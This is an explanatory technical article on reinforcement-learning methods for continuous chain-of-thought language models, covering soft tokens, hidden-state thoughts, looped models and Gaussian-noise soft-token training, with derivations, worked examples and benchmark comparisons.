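# Reinforcement learning methods for continuous chain-of-thought models

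## Continuous chains of thought and the missing likelihood

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software samples one token from these probabilities and adds it to the text the model reads at the next step. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate reasoning steps before answering, and each becomes input for the steps after it. Reinforcement learning has become a standard way to improve these chains. The model attempts a problem several times, a checker scores the final answers, and an update makes the choices in the better attempts more probable.

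In a continuous chain of thought, real-valued vectors replace sampled words in the intermediate reasoning. Reasoning in words draws two common complaints. First, as Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, most words in a reasoning chain serve only fluency while a few require hard planning, yet the model spends nearly the same computation on each. Second, sampling one token discards the rest of the distribution, including whatever the model had worked out about the alternatives. Vectors could ease both problems, but they also remove token sampling, which the ordinary reinforcement-learning update depends on.

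### Soft tokens, hidden-state thoughts and loops

Some notation first. Write $x$ for the prompt, $\theta$ for the model's weights, and $e(k)$ for the embedding of token $k$, which is the vector that stands for that token at the model's input. At position $i$ the model's last layer outputs a hidden state $h_i$, and a final matrix $W$ converts it into next-token probabilities, $p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_i)$. In ordinary chain of thought the next input is the embedding of a drawn token:

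$$k_i \sim p_i, \qquad \tilde e_{i+1} = e(k_i).$$

A soft token replaces the draw by a weighted average of all the embeddings:

$$\tilde e_{i+1} = \sum_k p_i[k]\, e(k).$$

*Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to reason with weighted averages of token embeddings that requires no training. If the model gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "subtract" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 of the first embedding plus 0.4 of the second. The method keeps only the most probable tokens and renormalises their probabilities. The soft phase ends when the end-of-thinking token becomes the most probable one, or after a run of steps at which the model is very confident. The model then samples its answer in ordinary tokens. On QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, the method raised average accuracy over four mathematics and science benchmarks from 83.84% with sampled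 reasoning to 86.32%, while using 11.6% fewer tokens. Zhang and colleagues argue that the mixture follows several reasoning paths at once. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) disputes this, arguing that models given soft inputs mostly follow the most probable token.

Zhang and colleagues' derivation of the soft token matters more here than the benchmark scores. A sampled token is a one-hot vector, all zeros except for a single 1, and the average of that random vector under $p_i$ is $p_i$ itself, which is the soft token. They then treat the answer's probability as roughly linear in each thought, which lets them replace a sum over every possible word chain with a single evaluation at the average. Linearity is a strong assumption for a deep network, but the derivation still shows that the averaging removes the randomness.

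The hidden-state thought skips the vocabulary altogether:

$$\tilde e_{i+1} = h_i.$$

In Coconut, the method of Hao and colleagues, special markers open and close a latent phase during which the model's last hidden state becomes its next input. A model can't make much use of such inputs without training, so Coconut needs a supervised warm start that begins with written reasoning and replaces the written steps with continuous thoughts in stages. Zhang and colleagues object that models above roughly 7 billion parameters usually have separate weights for the input embeddings and the output matrix, so a hidden state lies in a space that the input layer was never fitted to. Soft tokens avoid this problem because they are mixtures of embeddings the model was already trained on. Hidden-state thoughts are still possible at this scale, since Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State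 Recurrence*, trained them in an 8-billion-parameter model after a long supervised curriculum.

In a looped model the recurrence runs through depth instead of along the text. The model passes each position through the same stack of layers $M_\theta$ several times before it predicts anything:

$$h^{(r)} = M_\theta\big(h^{(r-1)}\big), \quad r = 1,\dots,N, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W h^{(N)}\big),$$

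where $h^{(0)}$ is the embedded text. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, pretrained a family of these called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and four loops, on 7.7 trillion tokens. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a variant that loops only the middle of the network and re-reads the embedded prompt at every pass. Its eight distinct layers unfold to an effective depth of 132 when the middle block runs 32 times. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) makes the case for counting this as a chain of thought at all, arguing that looped models can simulate chain-of-thought steps inside their loops. One difference from the other two forms will matter a good deal, however. A looped model still samples a token at every position, so its latent computation sits in between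 sampled tokens and does not replace them.

### Outcome reward for a chain of words

Suppose that the model reasons in words and that a checker gives each complete attempt, or rollout, a reward $R$ that depends only on the final answer. Write $o = (o_1, \dots, o_T)$ for all the tokens of the rollout, reasoning and answer together. Training should raise the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{o} \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\, R(o).$$

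The checker does not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient falls on $\pi_\theta$ alone. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla J = \sum_{o} \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\, R(o)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[ R(o) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid x, o_{<t}) \Big].$$

This is REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. It samples rollouts and raises the log-probability of the tokens in each one in proportion to that rollout's reward. The checker can be any program, because only the log-probability of the model's choices has to be differentiable. Every token in a rollout gets the same weight, so REINFORCE does not single out the step that earned the reward. It relies on good steps appearing more often in rewarded rollouts than in unrewarded ones, and this difference takes many rollouts to show.

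Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward reduces the noise. It costs nothing in accuracy as long as $b$ does not depend on the rollout it applies to, because $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla \log \pi] = b\,\nabla \sum_o \pi(o) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, recommend the leave-one-out baseline for language models. Sample $G$ rollouts for one prompt, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and compare each with the average of the others:

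$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

The number $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, leaving out the rollout's own reward is what keeps the estimate exactly unbiased. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and uses the whole group instead:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

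assigning that one number to every token of rollout $i$. The two are closer than they look. A line of algebra shows that $r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)$ is the leave-one-out advantage times $(G-1)/G$, so only the scale differs, together with the division by the standard deviation. Both vanish when every rollout in the group earns the same reward, and for that reason *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trains only on groups with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt. Both also sum to zero over the group, a fact that will turn out to be awkward for latent reasoning.

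GRPO takes one more device from an older method, proximal policy optimization. Rollouts are expensive, so a trainer may want several updates from one batch, and after the first update the weights no longer match the ones that generated the data. The correction is the likelihood ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid x, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_t \mid x, o_{<t})},$$

and each token contributes $\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$ to the objective. Take $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage. Once the token is more than 1.2 times as probable as it was, the clipped term is the smaller of the two, it is constant, and the token stops contributing any gradient. With a negative advantage and the same ratio of 1.3, the minimum picks the unclipped term, so the update can still undo the mistake. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*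 (2017) describes the result as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective. It is no hard limit, though: *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further without bounding the ratio itself. In the preference training that Ahmadian and colleagues studied, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and switching it off made no meaningful difference. Nothing guarantees that this carries over to latent reasoning. But even where clipping is idle, the ratio has to exist, and it requires a likelihood for the same choice under two sets of weights.

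A measure of success that recurs throughout this literature is pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of $k$ sampled attempts. For a problem with $c$ correct answers among $n$ samples, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over problems. With 2 correct answers out of 16, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is about 77%. A high pass@k beside a modest pass@1 means that the model can reach the answer but does not do so reliably. Researchers read it as a gauge of how widely the model explores, and exploration is precisely what a deterministic chain of thought puts in doubt.

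### What a deterministic thought takes away

When soft tokens or hidden-state thoughts $z_1, \dots, z_m$ replace the sampled reasoning tokens, each thought is a fixed function of what came before, $z_i = f_\theta(x, z_{<i})$. REINFORCE requires $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})$, but there is no usable density here because all of the probability sits on a single point (a Dirac mass, in the terms of Yang and colleagues). Treating the mass on that point as an ordinary probability does not help. The model produces its own thought with probability 1 whatever its weights are, so the logarithm and its gradient are both 0. The likelihood ratio is also unusable, because even a tiny update slightly changes the vector that $f_\theta$ gives, and the recorded thought then has probability 1 under the old weights and 0 under the new ones. Hao and colleagues state that the next-token distribution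 is not defined during Coconut's latent phase, although one can still compute $\mathrm{softmax}(W h_i)$ to probe what the state resembles.

With soft tokens, the missing likelihood is easy to overlook because the distribution $p_i$ is explicit. But the REINFORCE identity holds only for choices sampled from the distribution whose logarithm it differentiates, and the model averages over $p_i$ instead of sampling a token from it. Multiplying the reward by $\nabla \log p_i[k]$, where $k$ is the most likely token or any other favoured one, therefore gives a vector of the right shape, but not an estimate of the gradient of the expected reward.

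The second loss is variety. In *Multiplex Thinking*, Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that determinism makes decoded rollouts identical and so limits exploration. This is slightly too strong for a model that samples its answers, because rollouts for one prompt are then identical only up to the first sampled token. Exploration is still limited, though, because the rollouts share the same continuous thoughts up to that point.

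Consider the prompt "What is 17 × 6?" and suppose, to keep things short, that each candidate answer is a single token. The model runs three latent thoughts and then gives "102" a probability of 0.3 and "96" a probability of 0.7. Take two rollouts. The thoughts $z_1, z_2, z_3$ are the same in both, down to the last decimal. The first rollout draws "102" and earns 1; the second draws "96" and earns 0. The leave-one-out advantages are $+1$ and $-1$, and GRPO gives the same values, since the mean and the (population) standard deviation are both 0.5. The update is

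$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(102 \mid x, z) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(96 \mid x, z)\big].$$

If the model had reasoned in words, the first rollout might have contained "7 × 6 = 42" and the second "7 × 6 = 36". The update would then have raised the probability of "42" and lowered that of "36" at the step where the rollouts diverged. In the latent version, both rollouts follow the same latent path until the answer, so their rewards provide a comparison of answers but not of latent paths.

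Inventing a likelihood for the thoughts would not help either. Its gradient $g$ would be the same in both rollouts, so its total contribution would be $(+1)g + (-1)g = 0$. Advantages under either baseline sum to zero over the group, so the contributions would also cancel with thirty-two rollouts, at least when the answers have equal length and clipping is inactive. Solving the problem requires thoughts that differ between rollouts, rather than a larger group.

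Sampling more attempts also helps less when latent chains are deterministic. Thirty-two word chains can follow different lines of reasoning, but thirty-two deterministic latent chains all follow the same one and differ only in the answer sampled at the end. If that line of reasoning gives the right answer a probability of 0.001, a group of thirty-two contains a correct rollout only about 3% of the time. In the remaining groups, all the rewards are equal, so the model's parameters don't change.

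### Two routes for credit

It does not follow that outcome reward is powerless over a latent chain. The term $\log \pi_\theta(102 \mid x, z)$ depends on the weights twice, once directly, in the step that reads the thoughts and predicts the answer, and once through the thoughts themselves:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta} \log \pi_\theta\big(y \mid x, z(\theta)\big) = \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)}{\partial \theta} + \sum_i \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)}{\partial z_i}\, \frac{dz_i}{d\theta}.$$

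The sum on the right is backpropagated credit. In the multiplication example, it shifts $z_1, z_2, z_3$ in whatever direction makes "102" more probable relative to "96". The thoughts must be differentiable, as Coconut's are, but they need not be random or have a density. Hao and colleagues also backpropagate through the thoughts in supervised training, with a loss only on the text that follows them. With outcome reward, the same derivative is multiplied by the advantage, which determines its sign and size.

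The other route is score-function credit, and it requires the thoughts to be random. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, open it by adding Gaussian noise to soft tokens. The log-likelihood of the rollout then splits into two parts,

$$\log \pi_\theta(z, y \mid x) = \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z),$$

and the first part is exactly what the deterministic chain lacked. The update treats the recorded thoughts as fixed data, as it would treat recorded words, and raises the density of those that occurred in good rollouts. For noise of this kind either route gives an unbiased gradient. A trainer who applied both in full to the same thought would count its contribution twice.

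They differ greatly in the computation and sampling they require. With score-function credit, the recorded thoughts can all be fed to the model at once, so the training pass processes every position in parallel, as it does for text. Butt and colleagues report minimal overhead (one stored probability vector per step, plus the noise) and trained chains of hundreds of soft tokens. The drawback is statistical, because a single number for the whole rollout is used to credit hundreds of thoughts, and only repeated sampling separates the useful perturbations from those that had no effect. Butt and colleagues sampled 32 rollouts per prompt.

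Backpropagated credit is more informative per rollout because it supplies a separate direction for every thought, but computing it is slow and uses a lot of memory. Each thought depends on the one before it, so Coconut performs $n+1$ sequential forward passes for $n$ thoughts, which is hard to parallelise, and the backward pass has to go through all of them. Butt and colleagues blame this for Coconut's limit of six thoughts. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on processors with 95 gigabytes of memory, which could not hold the computation graph for a group of rollouts with many latent passes each. They therefore ran the latent steps with gradients switched off, although their equations allow backpropagation through those steps. In their abstract they describe propagating gradients through the recurrent latent computation, but in their limitations section they explain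 that the gradient flows only through the text segments and that the thoughts are shaped mostly by the supervised curriculum.

Looped models have similar compute and memory demands. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that every extra loop requires a full pass through the shared block, and that standard implementations also store a separate cache of attention keys and values for each loop. In pretraining, Geiping and colleagues backpropagate through only the last eight iterations, which makes memory use independent of the number of loops. Earlier iterations therefore get no direct gradient, but the layers that embed the prompt still do, because every iteration re-reads their output.

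### Three questions for every method

Two methods called GRPO can train a model's continuous thoughts in entirely different ways, so it is more useful to compare methods by where randomness enters, what likelihood the update uses, and how credit reaches the latent computation. The comparison below covers the unmodified forms.

| Form | Where randomness enters | Likelihood in the update | Route of credit to the reasoning |
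|---|---|---|---|
| Word tokens | Every reasoning and answer token | All sampled tokens | Score function |
| Soft tokens | Answer tokens only | Answer tokens only | Backpropagation only |
| Hidden-state thoughts | Text after the thoughts | Text after the thoughts | Backpropagation only |
| Looped model | Every output token | All sampled tokens | Score function for the tokens, backpropagation for the loops |

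Whether a model makes a random draw and whether it has a trainable likelihood are separate questions, because it can have one without the other. The model of Geiping and colleagues starts its loops from a state drawn at random from a Gaussian. The Gaussian has no trainable weights, so the gradient of its log-density is zero and the draw contributes nothing to the score-function gradient. The draw is not much use for exploration either, since the random start is there to promote convergence to a state that does not depend on it. Ouro has a trainable likelihood, because a small gate gives a probability of stopping after each loop, which defines a distribution over how many loops to run. At inference, however, Zhu and colleagues don't sample from this distribution but stop at the first loop where the accumulated probability crosses a threshold.

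The answers affect two distinct things, discovery and credit. Discovery is whether training ever produces a given latent strategy, so that reward can act on it. Credit is the part of the update that a given latent step receives for the final reward. Suppose that the better way to compute 17 × 6 is to take 20 × 6 and subtract 18. A model that reasons in words and opens with "20" one time in fifty will try this method in about one of every fifty rollouts, and if that rollout succeeds where the others fail, the update makes "20" more likely. A deterministic latent chain that starts with another method can't try this one by chance. Backpropagation can still move it towards the new method, but only if each small shift of the vectors along the way already makes the rewarded answers more likely. Adding noise to the latent thoughts may push a rollout onto the better method, but if the update contains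 neither a density for the noisy thoughts nor a gradient through them, the reward only changes how the model uses such thoughts to produce an answer and doesn't directly push it to produce them again. A supervised warm start can teach the model a strategy beforehand, so that it doesn't have to be discovered through reward, but the update must still give reward a way to strengthen it.

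## Gaussian noise added to soft tokens

Butt and colleagues change how the model reasons only by adding Gaussian noise to each soft token. They train existing open models using ordinary REINFORCE with the leave-one-out baseline, without example reasoning or a supervised warm start.

### From a mixture to a likelihood

Before the softmax, the model gives each token $k$ a score, or logit, $\ell_i[k]$ at latent step $i$. Dividing the logits by a temperature $\tau$ controls how peaked the resulting probabilities are. The next thought is then

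$$q_i = \mathrm{softmax}(\ell_i/\tau), \qquad \mu_i = \sum_k q_i[k]\,e(k), \qquad z_i = \mu_i + \sigma\varepsilon_i, \quad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal N(0, I),$$

and the model reads $z_i$ as its next input. The noise scale $\sigma$ is 0.33 times the root-mean-square norm of the token embeddings, a choice meant to keep the noise somewhat smaller than the embeddings themselves. That description fits if the root mean square runs over single coordinates, in which case the noise vector is about a third as long as a typical embedding.

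The two variants of the method differ only in temperature. Soft tokens use $\tau = 0.5$, which squares the ordinary probabilities and renormalises them, so a split of 0.6 and 0.4 becomes 0.69 and 0.31. Fuzzy tokens use $\tau = 0.0001$, which puts practically all the weight on the most probable token, so the thought is that token's embedding plus noise.

Since the noise is Gaussian, the log-density of a thought is a squared distance:

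$$\log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) = -\frac{\lVert z_i - \mu_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The model's weights affect the density of a recorded thought only through the mean $\mu_i$, which is the model's noise-free soft token. Raising that density therefore means moving $\mu_i$ closer to the recorded thought.

Because the chain of thought consists of vectors rather than text, the software records the most probable token at each step to detect when to stop. When these tokens end with "The final answer is:", or the chain reaches its maximum length, the latent phase ends and the model generates its answer in ordinary tokens.

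### One update by hand

Take a thought with only two coordinates. The mixture is $\mu = (1, 0)$, the noise carries it to $z = (1.2, -0.1)$, and $\sigma = 0.33$. The displacement is $(0.2, -0.1)$, with a squared length of 0.05, so the log-density is $-0.05/(2 \times 0.1089) \approx -0.23$, leaving out the constant. Its gradient with respect to the mean is

$$\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma^2} = \frac{(0.2, -0.1)}{0.1089} \approx (1.84, -0.92).$$

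If the rollout has an advantage of $+1$, the update pushes the mean along this vector, towards the recorded thought. A step of 0.01 would move the mean to about $(1.018, -0.009)$ and raise the log-density of the thought to $-0.19$. With an advantage of $-1$, the same step would move the mean away from the thought, to about $(0.982, 0.009)$, and lower the log-density to $-0.27$. The recorded thought doesn't change in either case. One rollout can't show whether the $+0.2$, the $-0.1$, or neither helped, but over many rollouts the displacements that made no difference cancel out.

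The mean can't move freely, however, because it has to remain a mixture of embeddings. The chain rule gives the credit that reaches each logit:

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})}{\partial \ell_i[k]} = \frac{q_i[k]}{\tau\sigma^2}\,\big(e(k) - \mu_i\big)\cdot\big(z_i - \mu_i\big).$$

Suppose $(1, 0)$ is an equal mixture of token A, with embedding $(1, 1)$, and token B, with embedding $(1, -1)$, at $\tau = 0.5$. The formula gives B a credit of $+0.92$ and A $-0.92$. The noise shifted the vector towards B, so a good reward makes B more probable. The displacement of 0.2 along the first coordinate affects neither logit, because every mixture of the two embeddings has a 1 there.

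For fuzzy tokens, $\tau = 0.0001$, so the top token has a weight of almost exactly 1, the others have weights of almost exactly 0, and the mean coincides with the top token's embedding. The credit from the same formula therefore vanishes at every logit, unless the top two logits are within about a thousandth of each other, in which case the factor $1/\tau$ makes it very large. Apart from such near-ties, the thought term can adjust the embedding vectors, if they are trainable, but not the choice between tokens. The reward still acts on the model's weights through the likelihood of the answer. Fuzzy training works about as well as soft training, as the results below show, so it is unclear how much the thought term contributes to either. The published ablations vary the noise scale, the place where the noise enters and the temperature, but none tests the thought term's contribution by removing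 it.

Training needs only one parallel pass, without Coconut's backpropagation through the whole chain, because the density of the chain is a product of conditional densities. For the squared distance in factor $i$, the model needs to compute only $\mu_i$, which it does from the stored thoughts before it. Generation remains sequential, as it is for words. Noisy thoughts also take more storage, since each step needs a full vector instead of the single index that identifies a word. In *SofT-GRPO*, Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe a practical drawback, which is that these vectors must be moved from the processes that generate rollouts to those that train on them.

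### Scores beside the untrained models

Butt and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.2 3B separately on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and DeepScaleR (another set of mathematics problems), Llama 3.1 8B only on GSM8K, and Qwen 2.5 3B only on MATH. They ran each configuration with three random seeds for 4,000 updates, using two prompts with 32 rollouts per prompt in each update. Chains had at most 128 thoughts on GSM8K and 512 on the other two sets. A correct answer earned a reward of 100, a wrong answer in the required box earned 10, and anything else earned 0, so the model could learn the format even from a group of rollouts with no correct answer.

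The table gives results with hard decoding, in which the trained model reasons in ordinary words. The first number in each cell is pass@1 with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word, and the second is pass@32 with words sampled at temperature 1.

| Model and training set | Test set | Untrained | Word training | Fuzzy training | Soft training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | GSM8K | 71.4 / 96.8 | 75.9 / 94.1 | 76.7 / 97.4 | 77.2 / 97.9 |
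| Llama 3B, GSM8K | MATH-500 | 38.0 / 82.0 | 34.6 / 72.4 | 42.6 / 83.2 | 43.5 / 84.8 |
| Llama 3B, MATH | MATH-500 | 38.0 / 82.0 | 49.1 / 78.7 | 48.5 / 81.5 | 44.5 / 82.2 |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | MATH-500 | 38.0 / 82.0 | 49.6 / 78.1 | 46.5 / 83.3 | 44.7 / 80.6 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | GSM8K | 82.6 / 98.5 | 81.2 / 95.1 | 83.7 / 98.2 | 82.6 / 98.3 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | MATH-500 | 44.4 / 79.8 | 20.2 / 45.4 | 44.6 / 83.1 | 44.7 / 83.9 |
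| Qwen 3B, MATH | MATH-500 | 29.0 / 81.0 | 59.0 / 83.6 | 58.1 / 84.4 | 54.7 / 84.4 |

Soft training's most striking advantage over word training is 24.5 points, for Llama 8B on MATH-500. The soft-trained model beats the untrained one by only 0.3 points there, with a standard deviation of 2.3 across seeds. On GSM8K, the set it trained on, its greedy score is the same as before training. Most of the apparent benefit is therefore that soft training avoided the serious damage word training did to this model.

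Pass@32 on the same test also rose, from 79.8% to 83.9%. On OlympiadBench, a harder set, it rose from 52.6% to 56.8% for the 8B model and from 52.3% to 58.6% for the 3B model trained on GSM8K. These gains over the untrained models appear on problems unlike those in training. Where training and test problems match, the results are less favourable. Llama 3B soft-trained on MATH has a pass@32 of 82.2%, practically the same as the untrained model's 82.0%, and its greedy score is 4.6 points below that of word training. Qwen has a similar greedy deficit of 4.3 points. On these problems, the abstract's claim of "parity" at pass@1 fits fuzzy training better than soft training.

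The untrained Qwen model tends to begin a new exchange with an invented user after answering, which breaks the evaluation. Its greedy score on GSM8K is only 8.9%, although its pass@32 is 95.1%. The large gains after training therefore come partly from learning when to stop.

To test whether training damaged the models outside mathematics, Butt and colleagues measured the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer (lower is better) on three general benchmarks. On ARC, a set of science questions, Llama 8B scores 2.82 untrained, 3.13 after word training, 2.81 after fuzzy training and 2.82 after soft training. Qwen scores 4.67 untrained, 5.62 after word training, 4.74 after fuzzy training and 5.49 after soft training, though the soft-training result varies widely across seeds. Accuracy on these benchmarks barely changes under any of the methods. Word training therefore made the models less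 confident in correct answers, a milder harm than the collapse on MATH-500.

The entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, shows a similar pattern. When the untrained Llama models sample words at temperature 1, their entropy climbs steeply along the chain. Word training flattens this curve until it resembles that of greedy decoding, while soft and fuzzy training leave it roughly unchanged. Butt and colleagues suggest that word training makes the model overconfident. A likely mechanism is that, in word training, sampling an improbable word can lead a rollout to a wrong answer, so the model learns to put less probability on such words. A soft token at $\tau = 0.5$ gives improbable words almost no weight, and a fuzzy token gives them none, so soft and fuzzy training lack this pressure. This would also explain why, on GSM8K after training on MATH, switching from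 greedy decoding to sampling lowers the word-trained Llama 3B's score only from 80.0% to 79.7%, but lowers the soft-trained model's score from 76.8% to 70.7%.

The experiments don't show whether the advantage at pass@32 would persist at a higher sampling temperature. All the models sampled at temperature 1, and a higher temperature might restore some variety to a sharpened model. The training loss also had no penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and training with discrete tokens might have preserved as much variety if it had included one.

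Reruns by other groups make the pass@32 claim less secure. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LEPO*, trained Qwen 7B, Qwen 3B and Llama 3B on a different mathematics set. With Gaussian soft tokens, the models averaged 62.3%, 54.8% and 55.1% at pass@32, below the untrained models' 64.0%, 61.5% and 57.0%. GRPO on words scored higher than both. Decoding may explain part of the discrepancy. Zhou and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6, and their 93.0% for Llama 3B on GSM8K is closer to the 94% to 95% that Butt and colleagues measured with noisy soft decoding than to the 98% they measured with words. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DLaR*, tested smaller models. Training with Gaussian soft tokens raised Llama 1B's average from 19.4% to only 19.8%, below GRPO's 21.5%, but on Qwen 1.5B it beat GRPO by 42.3% to 40.7% at pass@1 and 66.3% to 63.3% at pass@8. Both groups ran it as a baseline for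 their own methods, so neither had much reason to tune it.

### Why words work best after soft training

Butt and colleagues tested each model with words, fuzzy tokens and soft tokens, with and without randomness. Words generally scored highest, even for models trained on noisy mixtures. Llama 3B, trained with soft tokens on GSM8K, scores 77.2% on that benchmark with greedy decoding in words and 74.5% with noise-free soft decoding. With 32 attempts, it reaches 97.9% with sampled words and 94.2% with noisy soft tokens.

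The rule does not hold when the model gets a single random attempt. Noisy soft tokens then score 74.1%, compared with 70.5% for words sampled at temperature 1. On MATH-500, the scores are 40.7% and 37.0%. Gaussian noise of this size disturbs a chain less than word sampling does, so each attempt is more reliable but the attempts vary less from one another.

Soft training can improve word decoding because both use the same logits. To move a soft token towards a rewarded vector, the update has to change the token probabilities that produce the mixture (or the embeddings themselves), and the changed probabilities still apply when the model returns to writing words. Words also have the advantage of being all the model saw in pretraining, while noisy mixtures are new to it. Sampling a different word can also add variety by leading the chain to a different method, which a small displacement of a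 mixture seldom does.

A learned strategy that depended on carrying two words at once in one vector would fail once the model had to pick one. Scores did not fall with hard decoding, so the strategies behind these gains work with ordinary discrete tokens. This agrees with the earlier claim in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* that models given soft inputs mostly follow the top token. It also means the noise is useful mainly during training, since practitioners can deploy the resulting model with standard software.

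### Can reward be traced to particular tokens?

Zheng and colleagues argue that the Gaussian method can't attribute reward to token probabilities, for two geometric reasons. First, a vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has coordinates, so many sets of probabilities give the same mixture. Second, adding noise produces a vector that almost never equals any mixture of a few embeddings. The squared distance is therefore not a likelihood over token probabilities.

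Both facts are correct, but neither biases the gradient. REINFORCE needs only the density of the sampled vector, whether or not that vector is a mixture of embeddings. If two sets of probabilities have the same mean, they produce the same distribution over next inputs and so the same expected reward at that step, which means a correct gradient does not favor either set. The part of the noise that no mixture can reproduce, like the 0.2 in the worked example, adds variance to the reward but does not systematically push the logits in any direction.

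The objection is stronger once the model returns to decoding in words. If the example also includes a token C with embedding $(1, 0)$, certainty about C and an even split between A and B give the same soft token, but the first distribution produces C and the second produces A or B. Soft training treats the two distributions identically, even though the difference could matter when the model decodes in words. The procedure also has a small bias unrelated to the Gaussian noise. The most probable token determines when the latent phase ends, and that token depends on the weights, but the update ignores how changing the weights would shift the stopping point.

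Inefficiency is the more serious problem. Suppose that embeddings have 3,072 coordinates, as in Llama 3.2 3B, and that two words have uncorrelated embeddings. The distance between them is then about 78 times the root-mean-square coordinate ($\sqrt{2 \times 3072}$), but the noise along the line between them has a standard deviation of only 0.33 times that coordinate, so a typical draw covers 0.4% of the distance. If replacing the first word with the second would raise the chance of success by 0.5, and the chance rose evenly along the line, such a draw would raise it by about 0.002. With rewards of 0 and 1, it would take more than 50,000 rollouts for that effect to exceed even one standard error. Real training shares weights across problems and positions, so this is only a rough guide to how faint the signal is. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) makes a similar criticism, objecting that Gaussian noise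 explores the latent space at random and without bounds. Luo and colleagues add that noise of fixed strength can push thoughts out of the region in which the model reasons coherently.

Moving the noise closer to the token probabilities did not help, which suggests that poor attribution is not the main fault. When Butt and colleagues added noise to the logits of Llama 3B, greedy accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.0% for the untrained model to 60.0% with soft training and 66.8% with fuzzy training. Noise on the embeddings gave about 77%. Noise on the final hidden layer also failed. Restricting the noise to the five largest logits restored some learning, which fits their explanation that noise in too many dimensions obscures the signal. The amount of noise mattered less. Scales from 0.1 to 1.0 times the embedding norm all worked in fuzzy training, and learning collapsed only at 3.0.

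Zheng and colleagues' own results are further evidence against their diagnosis. When they added Gaussian noise to the token probabilities in their method, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 53.8%, compared with 56.3% for the untrained model with soft thinking and 61.4% with Gumbel noise, their preferred choice. Evidently, access to the probabilities is not enough by itself, and the form of the noise also matters. Their separate comparison with Butt and colleagues uses the latter's soft-decoding results, which had a MATH-500 pass@32 of 77.9%, although word decoding had reached 80.6%.

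### Letting the model learn its own noise

A fixed $\sigma$ adds as much noise to a step with one sensible continuation as to a step with several. *Think Silently, Think Fast* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoLaR, which learns how much noise to add, a few months before the method of Butt and colleagues. A small added network, the latent head, takes the model's hidden state as input and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the next latent vector. CoLaR then samples $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ as before, but $\sigma$ now varies from step to step.

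CoLaR's vectors are not mixtures of alternatives for one position. Each stands for several consecutive words of a reasoning chain, whose embeddings the software sums and divides by $\sqrt{c}$, where $c$ is the number of words. Learning to predict them requires written solutions, so CoLaR depends on a supervised warm start that Butt and colleagues do without. In the version that goes on to reinforcement learning, the head learns from a Gaussian likelihood of the true compressed embeddings. (The printed formula divides the squared error by $2\sigma$ where a Gaussian has $2\sigma^2$, probably a misprint.)

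A learned spread gives reward something else to adjust. For one coordinate,

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial \sigma} = \frac{(z-\mu)^2 - \sigma^2}{\sigma^3}.$$

With the earlier displacement of 0.2 and $\sigma = 0.33$, this is about $-1.9$. A good result therefore narrows the noise if the displacement was smaller than $\sigma$ and widens it if the displacement was larger. Training can explore more where exploration has led to good results, but it can also reduce the noise until little exploration remains, which can't happen when $\sigma$ is fixed. *GTS* (2026), a later related method, keeps the latent itself deterministic and uses GRPO to train a Gaussian distribution over the perturbation added to it.

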